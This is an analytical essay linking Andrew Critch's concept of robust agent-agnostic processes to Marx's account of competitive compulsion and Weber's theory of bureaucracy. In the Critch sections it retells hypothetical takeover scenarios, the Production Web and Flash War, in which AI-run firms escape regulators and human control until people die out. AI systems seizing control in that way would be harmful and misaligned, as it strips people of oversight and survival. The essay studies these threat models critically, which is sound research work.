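# Robust agent-agnostic processes and theories of structure and agency in social science

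## What a robust agent-agnostic process is

A robust agent-agnostic process, or RAAP, is a process among many agents that tends to play out whichever agents carry out its steps, and that recovers when something disturbs one of those steps. The agents can be people, companies, governments or computer programs. Wars and economies are examples, since a war or a market continues in much the same direction even as its generals or firms are replaced.

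Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, introduced the term "robust agent-agnostic process" (RAAP) on 31 March 2021 in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, an essay for people who study how AI might cause human extinction. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who has written on the political economy of reinforcement learning (a way of training AI systems through rewards), gave input on the concept. The essay describes "multipolar" scenarios, in which several AI-equipped powers exist side by side, rather than "unipolar" ones, in which a single power dominates. In each of its stories humanity dies out, and no single person, company or machine is the cause.

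Social scientists have debated a similar idea for more than a century. They disagree over whether markets, bureaucracies and class relations follow a course that the people in them can do little to change, or whether talk of such forces is only shorthand for what individuals choose to do. Critch's version has a practical consequence, because if correcting or replacing one agent would not change the outcome, then working on that agent alone will not prevent a disaster.

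Critch's everyday example is a group of people walking to a restaurant. If something distracts one of the walkers, who wanders off, the rest keep going and the straggler takes steps to catch up. Critch calls this robustness because the disturbance doesn't change where the group is heading, and the walkers' own responses repair it. (He wondered whether "resilient" might be the better word.) Agent-agnosticism is a separate property. Whoever is at the front does more to choose the path, and the person there may change several times on the way. The group needs someone to lead and others to follow, but it matters little who does which.

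A process can be robust or agent-agnostic without being both. In a line of people passing buckets to a fire, anyone can stand anywhere, but the water stops if one person leaves and nobody closes the gap, so the line is agent-agnostic but not robust. A tour party can carry on after losing any tourist, but perhaps not after losing the only guide who knows the way, so it is robust to most disturbances but not at all agnostic about who leads. Critch says only that robust agent-agnostic processes are "somewhat" agnostic, which seems right, since a group going to a restaurant would not get there if its leader had never heard of the place.

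He notes that it is sometimes easier to keep one walker away from the restaurant by talking the whole group out of going than by persuading that one person. He thinks something similar may hold for AI. Shutting down a particular system or company, or making it safe, would not be enough to avert some processes, and might even be harder than changing the structure of society. The example doesn't give enough support for that last comparison. Friends on a pavement can change their minds in one conversation because their consensus is fragile and they are all within earshot, but the people in an economy cannot all talk together like this.

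### The Production Web and its variants

Critch's main illustration is a story he calls the Production Web. In version 1a, researchers publish an algorithm that combines language processing with planning, and competing firms build management software on it. Managers find that the software can direct their staff for them. Companies that hold back fall behind, so nearly every industry adopts it. The most automated companies begin to trade mainly with one another. Together they cover materials, construction, utilities and robotic manufacturing, and eventually they need nothing from companies outside the web. One of them builds an engineering assistant that can improve the management software, and within a few years software and robots have replaced almost all the human workers, who leave with generous retirement packages.

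People meanwhile receive a flood of cheap goods, which makes it hard to bring an antitrust case against the companies, because the legal standard is consumer welfare. Board members can no longer tell whether their companies serve humanity or merely appease it. By the time everyone agrees that the companies are pursuing objectives at odds with human survival, the facilities are too well defended, and too essential to meeting basic needs, for anyone to stop them. Resources that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen, dwindle until humans can no longer survive.

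Critch then retells the story with some of the parts reassigned.

| Version | Who automates first | What happens to banking | What governments do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | Managers | Companies find banks too slow and switch to purely digital currencies | Regulators lose the paper trail and learn little from audits |
| 1b | Engineers, through a coding assistant; software for managers comes later | As in 1a | As in 1a |
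| 1c | Managers | Some banks automate themselves and keep the companies' business | Regulators demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules boom and stricter ones relax or lose significance |

In all three versions, automation rises amid competitive pressure to produce, human control falls, and people die out. Critch argues that in 1c it doesn't matter how or when banks and governments fall behind, provided they eventually do. Outpacing them is a task that any company or AI system might perform. He adds a much faster variant, 1d, in which programs that negotiate deals for payment in a digital currency make agreements with mining and construction companies within months. One of the programs buys controlling shares in major real estate companies, and free homes and cars soften opposition. Early in the second year, three of the programs begin covering the Earth with factories.

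These stories make the concept concrete, but one author wrote all the endings, so their agreement is not evidence that an economy would behave this way. Version 1c is the most useful for seeing what the claim depends on, because its regulators do their job better and still fail. They fail because countries also compete to attract companies, and that competition undoes what the regulators demand of the companies. A treaty that bound the stricter countries to act together would prevent this failure, and nothing in the rivalry between companies rules out such a treaty.

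A reviewer on the forum considered the essay one of the most important written on AI catastrophe, but was not convinced by an assumption behind nearly all its scenarios, that a large part of the economy always can and does make the most efficient change. Big companies can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers can object. The reviewer expected more work on the scenarios to resolve most of this problem. Other readers, including Paul Christiano and Carl Shulman, went further and doubted that companies run by AI systems faithful to their owners would end up in these scenarios at all.

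### Control loops

According to Critch, a process that recovers from disturbances probably does so through a control loop, a feedback that pushes it back on course. A thermostat works this way. When the room cools, the heating comes on and warms it. In the Production Web, the feedback is competition. A company that keeps its human managers closes deals more slowly than its rivals and loses business to them. It then either automates or shrinks as automated companies take over its customers. Both outcomes raise the share of production that runs without people, so the loop works even if the company never changes its mind. Banks go through both, losing their function to an automated alternative in 1a and automating themselves in 1c.

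Someone who has found the loop can forecast that machines will take over a function, without knowing which firm will do it or whether managers or engineers will go first. But the forecast is only as good as the account of the loop. The earlier work Critch lists includes the race to the bottom on safety, in which any AI company that keeps its standards falls behind. It also includes later policy research that found precedents for races to the top and to the middle, with competition likely to work differently across industries. So the direction in which competition pushes depends on what buyers, insurers and regulators reward.

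Deterrence, like competition, can be such a loop. In a story called Flash War, two countries use AI to watch each other's arsenals and try to deter each other with the threat of total retaliation. In one version, retaliation is automatic. In the other, human delegates watch the screens under public instructions to retaliate if they see an attack. In both versions, one country's system malfunctions and everyone dies. Both also share the practice of deterring major threats with major threats. Critch grants that one could also call the war an accident and that less error-prone detectors would make it less likely; he sees accident and process as complementary descriptions. But the human version ends the same way only if the delegates follow their instructions. A delegate who distrusts the alarm and waits would change the outcome, so the process is agent-agnostic only to the extent that the instructions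 leave the delegates no discretion.

Not all such processes are harmful. Critch endorses Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield's proposal for market-like competition among suppliers of regulation, which he reads as an attempt to set up a robust process that would protect society. He also recommends studying high-reliability organizations, whose routines and control loops keep them operating.

Critch declines to treat RAAPs as agents because he thinks this would cause more confusion than it is worth, and he puts "care" in quotation marks when he writes that competitive pressure is indifferent between his versions. He gives an informal definition for readers who insist on one, but advises against using it. Under this definition, a process running on a set of "host" agents would itself count as an agent if the boundary between it and its surroundings cut across the boundaries of the hosts, and if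 it tended to keep functioning when someone interfered with one of them. Declining to treat RAAPs as agents affects how one thinks about remedies, because one can bargain with, threaten or persuade an agent, but can only weaken a feedback or build another to oppose it. Critch recommends looking for control loops outside the usual cast of characters in stories about the future.

### Two explanations of the same disaster

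Critch writes that if a Production Web destroyed humanity, one could explain the outcome in two ways. The agent-focused explanation is that many agents caused it together, each playing a significant role and none primarily responsible. The agent-agnostic explanation is that competitive pressure to increase production created processes that gradually took control of the world away from people and then drove them extinct.

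Someone who thinks in terms of agents will try to ensure that all of them have strong preferences against human marginalization and extinction, while someone who thinks in terms of the process will try to reduce competitive pressure to a tolerable level and introduce demonstrably more cooperative ways of interacting. Critch regards the two accounts as compatible, like chemical and biological descriptions of the human body, and calls both kinds of intervention valuable and arguably necessary. He does not say how much pressure would be tolerable in a given industry, or what stakeholders would have to see before they accepted a new arrangement as more cooperative.

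The comparison with chemistry and biology supports less than it may appear to. Two descriptions of the same events can both be true while one leads to a much easier or more reliable remedy, as when a doctor chooses between a drug and a change of diet. Showing that the accounts are compatible therefore doesn't settle what to work on next, which is largely what Critch's critics were arguing about.

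Gilbert, commenting as tkgilbert, gave the concept a more sociological reading. He used "agent-agnostic" for settings in which roles, such as producer and consumer in a market, explain the major decisions behind path-dependent behaviour (where earlier steps narrow later ones) better than particular agents do. On this view, before asking what individual firms may do, an analyst should ask whether the market has monopolies or unions, where regulation fits in, and whether the regulated firms are likely to capture the regulator. In a further comment he named certain forms of market failure as the most likely path to multipolar disaster, and suggested that they might require new grounds for antitrust enforcement against AI firms.

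Critch's definition depends on what would happen if other agents took the steps, while Gilbert's gloss depends on which explanation is better, so an outcome can pass one test and fail the other. For example, two sets of managers might automate a company, one out of fear of a rival and the other out of enthusiasm for the software. The result would be the same, but a full explanation of either case would still have to mention the managers.

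### Structure, agency and the substitution test

Critch lists several precursors, including Scott Alexander's essay "Meditations on Moloch", which uses the name of an ancient demon for whatever perpetuates a system that everyone hates, and the idea of "structural risk" from Zwetsloot and Dafoe's *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019). He also says that researchers in the humanities and social sciences were doing most of the work of discovering such risks and drawing attention to them. He borrows the concept of a field from sociology, meaning a social arena whose surrounding structure explains how the agents in it behave.

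Structure here means the lasting relations, rules and resources within which people act. Agency is the capacity of a person or organization to act otherwise and to make a difference by doing so. A role is a position with expected tasks, such as buyer, manager or regulator, that different agents can fill. Roles connect structure and agency, and sociologists often define social institutions in terms of them. Jonathan Turner's definition, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Institutions*, starts with "a complex of positions, roles, norms and values".

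Zwetsloot and Dafoe distinguish structure from agency by what a policy would need to change. Someone worried about misuse of AI wants to change a malicious person's motives or access, and someone worried about accidents wants a more careful engineer. In both cases, changing one agent could greatly reduce the harm. A structural perspective assumes that in many situations such a change would leave the risk about the same. They suggest that, with an avalanche, it may be more useful to ask what made the slope so steep than what set the snow moving. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a later forum post, treats Critch's concept as essentially the same idea, although Critch thought that Zwetsloot and Dafoe had paid too little attention to the control loops that keep such processes going.

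A substitution test can show whether a process is agent-agnostic. If the outcome would be the same when different agents filled the same roles, with the same rules and resources, the process is agent-agnostic with respect to that outcome.

Whether a process counts as agent-agnostic depends on how finely one describes the outcome, how many agents one replaces, and what one replaces them with. Replacing every chief executive in an industry might not change the fact that most management jobs go to software, but replacing one might change whether a particular company automates in a particular year. Swapping one firm for a similar firm is a mild test. The Production Web would fail a severe test that swaps every firm for one that would rather close than automate. Replacing agents also tests only half of Critch's concept. To test whether a process is robust, one has to disturb it and see whether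 it returns to its course.

A structure can also look stronger than it is because the people in it are similar. According to Understanding Society (2021), institutions such as families, schools, armies and workplaces give people the mental frameworks through which they see their situation. A new manager who came up through the same schools and firms as the old one may act the same way because of that shared background, even if the position allows other choices. A replacement from outside, human or machine, might act differently in the same job.

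A fatal crash involving one of Uber's self-driving cars in early 2018 shows how hard the test is to apply. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, but investigators later found that it had detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched that brake off because they feared that oversensitive braking would make the car look bad beside competitors' cars. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering whether to cut the unit. Zwetsloot and Dafoe take this as a case of structure producing what looked like a technical accident. The pressures make it plausible that other engineers would also have switched off the brake, but establishing this would take evidence that comparable teams under similar pressure did much the same.

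Political scientists have long asked the same question about leaders, whether the outcome depends on who they are. Fred Greenstein opened *The Impact of Personality on Politics* with the claim that much political activity makes sense only if one considers the actors' personal characteristics as well as their roles and circumstances. According to Good Authority, he thought leaders matter only in some situations, since they are interchangeable in routine decisions and almost anyone would run for the door if the room were on fire.

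## Marx on competition as a force over capitalists

Unlike Greenstein, Karl Marx left personality out of his analysis from the start. In the preface to *Capital Volume One*, his 1867 study of how capitalism works, he writes that individuals enter the book only as "personifications of economic categories", meaning that they stand for class relations and class interests. For Marx, a capitalist is anyone who uses money to hire workers and sell what they make for more than it cost. Surplus value is the value that workers add beyond the value of their own wages, and in Marx's theory it is the source of the capitalist's gain.

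Marx calls capitalists personifications of capital because he considers them only so far as they do what their position requires, much as one can describe a goalkeeper's job without asking who is in goal. For the same reason he refuses to hold an individual responsible for relations "whose creature he socially remains", however far that person rises above them in private. Marx often makes "capital" the subject of his sentences, but his argument doesn't depend on this figure of speech, because an owner, a worker or a magistrate carries out each step.

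Marx explains in chapter 24 why he thinks this method is fair to owners. A miser and a capitalist both pursue wealth for its own sake, but the miser does so out of personal eccentricity, and the capitalist because he is one of the wheels in a "social mechanism". Competition forces him to keep enlarging his capital to preserve it, and he can enlarge it only by reinvesting part of the surplus.

Marx then qualifies this by calling the owner's division of the surplus between spending and reinvestment a "deliberate act". As capitalism matures, the owner "ceases to be the mere incarnation of capital" and learns to enjoy himself. In Manchester early in the eighteenth century, a manufacturer who served his guests a pint of foreign wine could expect remarks from all his neighbours; by the century's last decades, expense and luxury were common in the trade. Some display even helps business, because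 signs of wealth make it easier to get credit. So the position requires owners to reinvest enough to stay in business, but beyond that they can differ.

### How one producer forces the rest to follow

In chapters 10 and 24, Marx uses the phrase "external coercive laws" for the pressure that rival capitalists put on one another. He shows how this pressure works in chapter 12, with an example in old British money, in which twelve pence (d.) make a shilling (s.).

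Suppose an hour's labour adds sixpence of value, so that a twelve-hour day adds six shillings. In that day a worker makes 12 articles, each of which uses up sixpence worth of materials and equipment. Each article is therefore worth a shilling, half from the materials and equipment and half from the labour. The worker's wage is five shillings, which takes ten hours to earn back, and the owner keeps the shilling of value added in the other two hours.

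One owner finds a way to make 24 articles in the same day. The day's labour still adds six shillings, spread over twice as many articles, so each carries threepence of new value and is worth ninepence in all. But the going price depends on the labour the trade normally needs, and by that standard each article is still worth a shilling. At that price he would gain an extra threepence on each. But he has twice as many to sell, so he drops the price to tenpence to find buyers and still gains an extra penny on each.

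| Producer | Articles a day | Price each | Takings | Means of production | Wage | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, on the old method | 12 | 12d. | 12s. | 6s. | 5s. | 1s. |
| The innovator | 24 | 10d. | 20s. | 12s. | 5s. | 3s. |
| A rival who keeps the old method and matches the price | 12 | 10d. | 10s. | 6s. | 5s. | loss of 1s. |
| Everyone, on the new method | 24 | 9d. | 18s. | 12s. | 5s. | 1s. |

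Marx works out the first two cases, and the other two follow from his figures. He also expresses the innovator's gain in hours. The worker now covers the five-shilling wage in 7½ hours instead of 10, which leaves the owner 4½ hours of surplus labour instead of 2.

The law is coercive because rivals who keep the old method can be made to lose money. The old method costs eleven shillings for 12 articles, or elevenpence each, so a rival loses money at any price below elevenpence. He must copy the new method or leave the trade. Once everyone has copied it, the price falls to ninepence and the extra surplus value vanishes. Each owner again earns a shilling a day, but nobody can return to the old method, because the articles would cost elevenpence to make and sell for ninepence. The trade now produces twice as much, and unless buyers want twice as much, some producers will have to close even though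 they adopted the new method.

This argument doesn't need Marx's view that labour is the source of value, because the table relies only on buyers preferring the lower of two prices. In a footnote, Marx quotes a 1720 pamphlet on the East India trade, whose author argues that if a neighbour uses little labour and sells cheap, one must find a way to sell as cheaply as he does.

The theory of value adds an account of who gains in the end. If the cheaper goods are ones that workers live on, or go into making such goods, it costs less to keep a worker. In Marx's figures, the value of a day's labour then falls from five shillings to three, and every employer's surplus rises from one shilling to three, with the working day still at twelve hours. An owner who cuts the cost of shirts contributes to this, whether or not he means to. G. A. Cohen and Jon Elster later disagreed over when such useful effects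 can explain a practice. Marx's account of who gains is harder to accept than his argument about rivals, because it assumes that wages fall with the cost of living, and workers who can bargain may keep some of the gain.

### The potteries memorial

Marx's best evidence that owners felt this pressure is a petition from owners themselves, which he quotes in a footnote to chapter 10. Early in 1863, 26 firms with large potteries in Staffordshire, including Josiah Wedgwood & Sons, petitioned a government commission on children's employment. They deplored the evils of child labour in their trade, but wrote that no "scheme of agreement between the manufacturers" could prevent these evils, and asked for "some legislative enactment". Marx cites the petition to support his claim that overwork does not depend on the good or ill will of the individual capitalist.

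The memorial alone doesn't prove this. These were big firms, and a law that raised everyone's costs might have hurt their smaller competitors more, so they had a reason to ask for one even if they could have managed without it. Marx's Blackburn case, in the same note, is more persuasive because the manufacturers there did reach an agreement. When the price of cotton rose, they agreed to run their mills for shorter hours until about the end of November 1871. Meanwhile the richer firms, which spun as well as wove, used the reduced output to expand at the expense of the small ones. The small employers then urged their workers to campaign for a nine-hour day and promised money to support them.

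Marx found other employers who had tried to act alone. Cooksley, a nail and chain maker in Bristol, voluntarily adopted the rules of the Factory Acts, the laws on working hours. Neighbouring works then hired its boys after six in the evening, and the firm complained that it was losing part of their strength. A London box maker named Simpson said he felt restless at night after closing, fearing that others were working later and taking his orders. Cooksley shows that an owner could behave better than the competition and lose by it without being ruined at once. Competition is "coercive" in that whoever chooses differently first bears the loss, even though other choices are possible.

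### What the Factory Acts did

Between 1802 and 1833 Parliament passed five labour laws but voted no money to enforce them, and owners ignored them. The Act of 1833, for cotton, wool, flax and silk mills, limited children aged 9 to 13 to eight hours a day and young people aged 13 to 18 to twelve. But it let owners place those hours anywhere between 5.30 in the morning and 8.30 in the evening. Owners moved children about in overlapping shifts, called relays, which inspectors could not track. In 1844 Parliament ruled that everyone's hours should be counted by a public clock from when the first child or young person started in the morning, and extended the twelve-hour limit to women. In 1847 it voted a ten-hour day for women and young people, to start in May 1848.

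Mill owners brought the relays back, and magistrates, some of them mill owners, allowed it. In Stockport, a cotton spinner called Eskrigge had devised a relay plan. He sat on the bench that acquitted another spinner of using it, and then introduced it in his own mill. The factory inspector Leonard Horner brought ten prosecutions and won the magistrates' support in one. In February 1850 the Court of Exchequer held that the wording of the 1844 Act made its rule against relays meaningless.

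Workers in Lancashire and Yorkshire responded with threatening meetings. Some owners complained too, because firms in the country, unlike those in large towns, could not find enough workers to run relays. Parliament compromised that August. Women and young people would work 10½ hours on weekdays, slightly longer than before, but they would all work within the same twelve-hour span and take their meals at the same time. This ended relays for them, and a further Act in 1853 closed the remaining loophole for children.

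Parliament began regulating the potteries in 1864. Manufacturers had said that the nature of the work made regulation impossible, but their objections disappeared within sixteen months. The firms found new ways of preparing clay and built better drying stoves. Inspectors reported that owners had cleaned more than 200 workshops, some for the first time in 20 years. The cost of earthenware didn't rise, and exports in 1865 were worth £138,628 more than the average for the previous three years. Marx takes the exports as proof that the owners' fears were groundless, but those three years fell during the American Civil War, and some of the increase may have come from trade recovering, so the new stoves and unchanged costs are better evidence.

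A law could do this because an owner no longer lost orders by acting before his rivals. If every pottery must send its children home at the same hour, none loses business by doing so. Owners still compete, but by improving their kilns instead of lengthening the working day. Competition may also help to spread the rule, since owners who obey it want it to cover their rivals. Marx says Parliament was finally forced to extend the Acts by this demand for equal conditions and by the fact that employers restrained in one place made up for it more recklessly elsewhere.

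But the remedy depended on who had power. Marx describes the normal working day as the result of a long civil war, more or less hidden, between capitalists and workers. Mill workers had campaigned for a ten-hour day since the late 1830s, and they found allies among the Tories, whose landowning supporters were furious with the manufacturers over the repeal of the Corn Laws (duties that had kept grain prices, and so rents, high). In mining, where landlords and capitalists had the same interests, legislation came slowly and there were few inspectors. The contrast shows that the state did not automatically correct an industry's abuses, even when they were well known.

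The Acts also left some effects of competition in place. They forced owners to spend more on machinery and buildings, which ruined small masters and concentrated production in larger firms. Doctors agreed that each worker needed at least 500 cubic feet of air, but a law requiring it would have expropriated thousands of small employers at once, and Parliament never passed one. Marx concludes that regulation cannot go beyond a certain limit while production remains capitalist. He writes in the preface that a society cannot abolish the phases of its development by law, but can "shorten and lessen the birth-pangs".

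### Competition as the cause, or as the means of enforcement

On the first of two readings, competition causes the pressure, and if rivalry disappeared, owners would be free to treat workers and customers as they liked. The table supports this reading, since the rival loses nothing without the innovator's lower price.

On the other reading, competition enforces a pressure that comes from capitalist social relations. Owners produce for sale and profit and hold the machines and materials, while workers have only their capacity to work to sell. An owner in that position has a reason to lengthen the day and cheapen labour even without rivals, and competition prevents him from ignoring it. Marx makes this point in chapter 12, where he writes that no one can analyse competition scientifically without first grasping "the inner nature of capital", just as no one can understand the apparent motions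 of the planets without knowing their real ones. Michael Heinrich, Moishe Postone and Søren Mau, in his *Mute Compulsion*, all trace the pressure to these relations and not to rivalry alone. Postone compared the pattern in Marx's example to a treadmill, because each gain in productivity becomes the new norm and everyone has to raise productivity again.

If competition causes the pressure for longer hours and cheaper labour, merging all the firms in a trade or letting them agree on standards should relieve it. If competition only enforces a drive for profit that capitalists already have, a single merged firm would still seek both, though less urgently. The English cotton trade offers a partial test. From 1770 to 1815 its manufacturers had a monopoly of machinery and of the world's markets, and the trade had only 5 bad years in 45. Between 1815 and 1863 it had 28 bad years out of 48. Yet Marx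 dates the most violent lengthening of the working day from the last third of the eighteenth century, when conditions were easiest for manufacturers. This supports the view that profit-seeking was enough to lengthen the day. But English manufacturers held the monopoly as a group and still competed with one another, so the case doesn't settle the matter.

In *The agency-structure antinomy as social form*, Casanova (2026) extends a German school of Marx interpretation, the Neue Marx-Lektüre ("new reading of Marx"). He argues that the split between free agents and external structures, which sociologists usually take as their starting point, is itself a product of capitalist relations. If so, the substitution test makes full sense only in a society like ours. This seems too strong, since older societies had kings, priests and stewards whose offices outlasted them, and people could ask whether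 a different king would have gone to war. More plausibly, capitalism made being replaceable an everyday condition of earning a living. Marx quotes the colonial theorist Edward Gibbon Wakefield, who wrote in 1833 that overworked labourers died off strangely fast, but that "a frequent change of persons makes no alteration in the scene".

### Monopolies, cushions and states

An obvious objection is that real firms often have far more room to resist competitive pressure than the producers in the table. The rival in the table has a margin of one penny an article, which a twopenny price cut wipes out. A firm with a larger margin, or an owner with savings, could keep the old method for years. A firm whose customers cannot easily go elsewhere may not have to match the price at all, and a cartel can hold the price at a shilling. In each case the innovator still gains by cutting costs, but the others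 can keep the old method without being penalized, at least for some time.

Marx can partly answer this objection, because high profits attract new capital and so tend to bring competitors into a comfortable trade. This works where outsiders can enter the trade, and much less well where a patent, a state licence or the size of existing firms keeps them out. His own account of the Factory Acts strengthens the objection, since he says they helped give large capitalists a monopoly. If competition tends to leave a few large firms, it also tends to produce the firms best able to resist it. The strength of the compulsion therefore varies, and judging it in a given industry requires measuring margins, entry and switching.

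States also weaken the compulsion, but they may face competition from other states. British mill owners defended relays as the only way to keep the country's industrial supremacy under the Ten Hours Act. In 1855 a factory inspector estimated that Prussian factory workers worked at least ten hours a week more than English ones. Yet English cotton, which Marx calls the country's model industry, boomed from 1853 to 1860. In Critch's version 1c of the Production Web, countries with strict rules relax them or lose significance. The cotton trade shows that this need not happen, at least to a country that starts ahead. England had the most advanced factories in the world, and a weaker competitor might not have done as well under the same rules.

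### Where Marx and Critch part

Marx and Critch agree that replacing a greedy owner with a kind one would change little, and that rivals compensate when one firm stops acting like the others. Marx wrote that the prospect of the "final depopulation of the human race" influences capital about as much as the thought that the earth may one day fall into the sun.

But Marx's process requires human workers, unlike Critch's. In the shillings example, all the new value comes from the worker's twelve hours. Without the worker there would be no surplus value, however many articles the machines produced. A Production Web in which software and robots trade with one another would therefore not be capitalism as Marx understood it, and his theory gives little guidance about what it would do. Critch's argument relies only on the point about underselling from the 1720 pamphlet, which holds whether or not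 the producers employ anyone.

The pressure Critch describes can therefore continue in conditions where Marx's would end. Critch wants to reduce competitive pressure to a tolerable level, while Marx thought the pressure would return in other forms as long as one class owned the means of production and another had to sell its labour. He expected the workers to end this themselves, and the Factory Acts gave him some reason to. The workers had leverage because the mills could not run without them. In 1859 and 1860, when some owners offered higher pay for overtime, the spinners gave notice that they would work no more than 60 hours a week, and the experiment ended. In the Production Web, the workers have already retired on generous terms, so the companies would lose nothing if they refused to work.

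## Weber's iron cage and why organizations grow alike

In Marx's account, owners reinvest because rivals will undersell them if they don't. The German sociologist Max Weber, writing about forty years after *Capital*, also thought modern people work and accumulate under compulsion, but he argued that the compulsion grew out of something people had once chosen. He made the argument in *The Protestant Ethic and the Spirit of Capitalism* (1905), a study of the Puritans and other strict Protestants of the seventeenth century.

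The Puritans thought of work as a calling, a task that God had set for each person. Doing it faithfully was the best and often the only way to feel certain of God's grace. They also disapproved of luxury and of living like feudal lords, so a prosperous merchant could do little with his profits except reinvest them. The belief in a calling also gave him conscientious workers.

At this stage it mattered a great deal who the people were. In the North American colonies, adventurers wanted to set up plantations with indentured servants and live as lords, while the Puritans beside them had a middle-class outlook. English writers of the time similarly thought Dutch capital was strong because the newly rich in Holland did not regularly put their money into land.

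But the way of life undermined the belief behind it. Weber quotes John Wesley, the founder of Methodism, who feared that religion makes people industrious and frugal, that industry and frugality make them rich, and that riches destroy religion. By Benjamin Franklin's time, in the eighteenth century, the religious basis had died away but the attitude to work remained. "The Puritan wanted to work in a calling; we are forced to do so," Weber writes. The economic order, which now depends on machine production, determines the lives of everyone born into it, including people who are not in business. Weber thought it might do so until the last ton of coal had burnt.

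On Weber's account, a process can become agent-agnostic over time. Replacing the Puritans with plantation adventurers would have produced a different economy in 1650, but by 1905 employers and workers of any faith or none would keep capitalism going. Weber supports the claim about the seventeenth century by comparing groups, but he defends the claim about his own time in only a few sentences at the end and says little about how machine production compels people to act this way. Marx's argument about underselling would fill this gap. Weber also warns against reading him as saying that ideas alone drive history, a view he thought as one-sided as saying that material conditions alone do.

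### A cage or a shell

The Puritan preacher Richard Baxter wrote that concern for worldly goods should lie on a saint's shoulders like a light cloak, easy to throw aside. In Weber's closing image, the cloak has become a *stahlhartes Gehäuse*. Talcott Parsons translated this into English in 1930 as "iron cage", which became one of the best-known phrases in social science. According to Baehr (2001), in *The "Iron Cage" and the "Shell as Hard as Steel"*, "shell as hard as steel" is a more faithful translation.

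In 1975 Parsons did not remember being aware of any literary source for his choice, but in 1979 he was fairly sure he had looked up John Bunyan's *The Pilgrim's Progress*, the Puritan allegory in which a man who has lost God's grace sits despairing in an iron cage. Baehr thinks the comparison misleads. Bunyan's man is being punished, while the people Weber imagines at the end of this development are comfortable and pleased with themselves. A cage also fits badly with a cloak, which is something people wear. And Weber could have written *eiserner Käfig* if he had meant an iron cage.

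The choice between "cage" and "shell" affects what one would expect a reform to achieve. A prisoner in a cage keeps his own wishes and abilities and can leave if someone opens the door, whereas a shell is part of the animal that lives in it. If capitalism is a shell, it has changed what people want, and removing the outside pressure would not by itself make them live differently. Richard Swedberg, another Weber scholar, disagreed with Baehr about the target of the image, which he thought expressed the suffering of the ordinary industrial worker. Weber's description of people "forced" to work fits Swedberg's reading, and his scorn for self-satisfied specialists fits Baehr's, so the passage probably contains both ideas.

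Many writers also credit Weber with the phrase "iron cage of bureaucracy". Baehr calls this a mistake, since the passage is about the economic order. But Weber did connect the image to bureaucracy in 1917, when he called it a "living machine". He wrote that, together with the lifeless machines of the factory, it was producing the *Gehäuse* of a future serfdom.

### Why bureaucracy is hard to destroy

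Weber's fullest account of bureaucracy is in *Economy and Society* (1922), published after his death. In a bureaucracy, rules divide the work into offices with fixed duties and limited powers, and higher offices supervise lower ones. Officials record their business in files and keep it apart from their private homes and money. They have specialist training, work full-time for a salary, and apply general rules instead of granting favours. Governments, large companies, churches and political parties can all have these features.

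Together these arrangements separate the work from the person doing it. When an official leaves, the files preserve what he knew about each case, the rules guide his successor, and the training ensures that a successor exists. An official also owes loyalty to the purpose of the office, whereas a feudal vassal owed it to a particular lord. Weber says that once an office exists, a vacancy will always be filled.

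Weber thought bureaucracy spread because it was technically superior, much as machines are to production by hand. It was faster, more precise and more predictable than its main rival, administration by notables, local men of standing who governed in their spare time. Businesses wanted this kind of public administration because they needed to calculate the results of their decisions. But if a form of organization spreads because it is efficient, a more efficient one could later replace it, so Weber needed a further argument for bureaucracy's permanence.

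Weber's argument starts with the individual official, who depends on his post for his living and handles only a small part of the work. Weber compares him to a cog in a machine that only those at the top can start or stop. Officials as a group want the machine to keep running because they live by it. The people they govern need it too, because few of them have the training to take over and a sudden stop would cause chaos. The followers of the anarchist Mikhail Bakunin hoped to end domination by destroying public documents, but Weber thought this naive, because officials and the public would go on obeying the rules from habit. Commanders rely on the same habit when they re-form beaten troops.

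In Critch's terms, this is a control loop. An interruption creates an urgent need for the service, and trained people respond by restoring the arrangement they already know.

Weber claimed that a bureaucracy will work for anyone who gains control of it. An enemy who occupies a country need only replace the top officials, and the rest will carry on because that suits everyone, including the enemy. Otto von Bismarck, who dominated German government for decades, had removed every independent statesman from among his ministers. When he retired, he was surprised that they kept running their offices as if one official had merely been swapped for another. The French administration had stayed essentially the same through every change of ruler since Napoleon's empire. Weber thought this had made true revolutions almost impossible there, and that new rulers instead took over the existing state by coup.

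This is a limited substitution claim. Replacing one trained clerk with another leaves the work unchanged. The organization also survives a change of ruler, but it may then do quite different things, because Weber regards bureaucracy as a precision instrument that can serve many different interests. For example, a tax office under occupation still collects taxes, but the invader spends them. Critch makes a stronger claim about the Production Web, that its direction as well as its survival stays the same whoever takes part.

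Weber's examples also come mostly from cases in which the bureaucracy survived, but his own history includes the Roman Empire, which fell apart while it was becoming more bureaucratic. This was partly because the taxes that paid for its army and officials pushed people back towards producing only for their own needs. Bureaucracy requires a steady income. Where rulers paid officials in grain or other goods and the payments became irregular, officials took what they needed directly from the people in their districts, and an office could gradually turn into private property. So Weber overstates the case when he calls a fully developed bureaucracy "practically unshatterable", since it seems to survive the loss of its ruler much better than the loss of its revenue.

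### What a leader can change

Later social scientists regard Weber as a founder of methodological individualism, the view that explanations of social outcomes must be based on what individuals do and believe. His account of bureaucracy fits this view. Each step depends on what officials, rulers or subjects want, fear or are used to doing, and he did not think the bureaucracy had purposes of its own.

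He also hoped that exceptional individuals could redirect it. He called leaders charismatic when people follow them because they believe in their extraordinary personal gifts, and not because of rules or custom. At the end of *The Protestant Ethic* he wonders whether "entirely new prophets" will arise, and after the First World War he defended a German democracy built around strong elected leaders. In a more everyday example from *Economy and Society*, elected mayors and their appointees carried out most of the great reforms of American city government. Weber called this "caesarist" because the mayors drew their authority from the voters and chose their staff freely.

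These hopes are consistent with the cog and the conqueror. If only people at the top can change the machine's course, then it matters a lot who they are, and officials who obey an invader can also serve a reformer. But such a leader needs officials to carry out his plans, and his movement may later turn into a bureaucracy. Weber says that early Christian bishops and priests drew their authority from personal charisma but later became officials of a church.

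Weber saw rivalry between organizations as another check. Baehr quotes his 1917 argument that abolishing private capitalism would not break the steel shell of industrial work, because the state bureaucracy would then rule alone. Weber thought miners and railway workers employed by the Prussian state were less free than those in private companies, since they had no opposing power to appeal to. Competition between firms, which in Marx's account forces owners to drive their workers harder, gives workers some protection in Weber's account, because the state and private employers limit each other.

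### Keeping the cage and changing the cause

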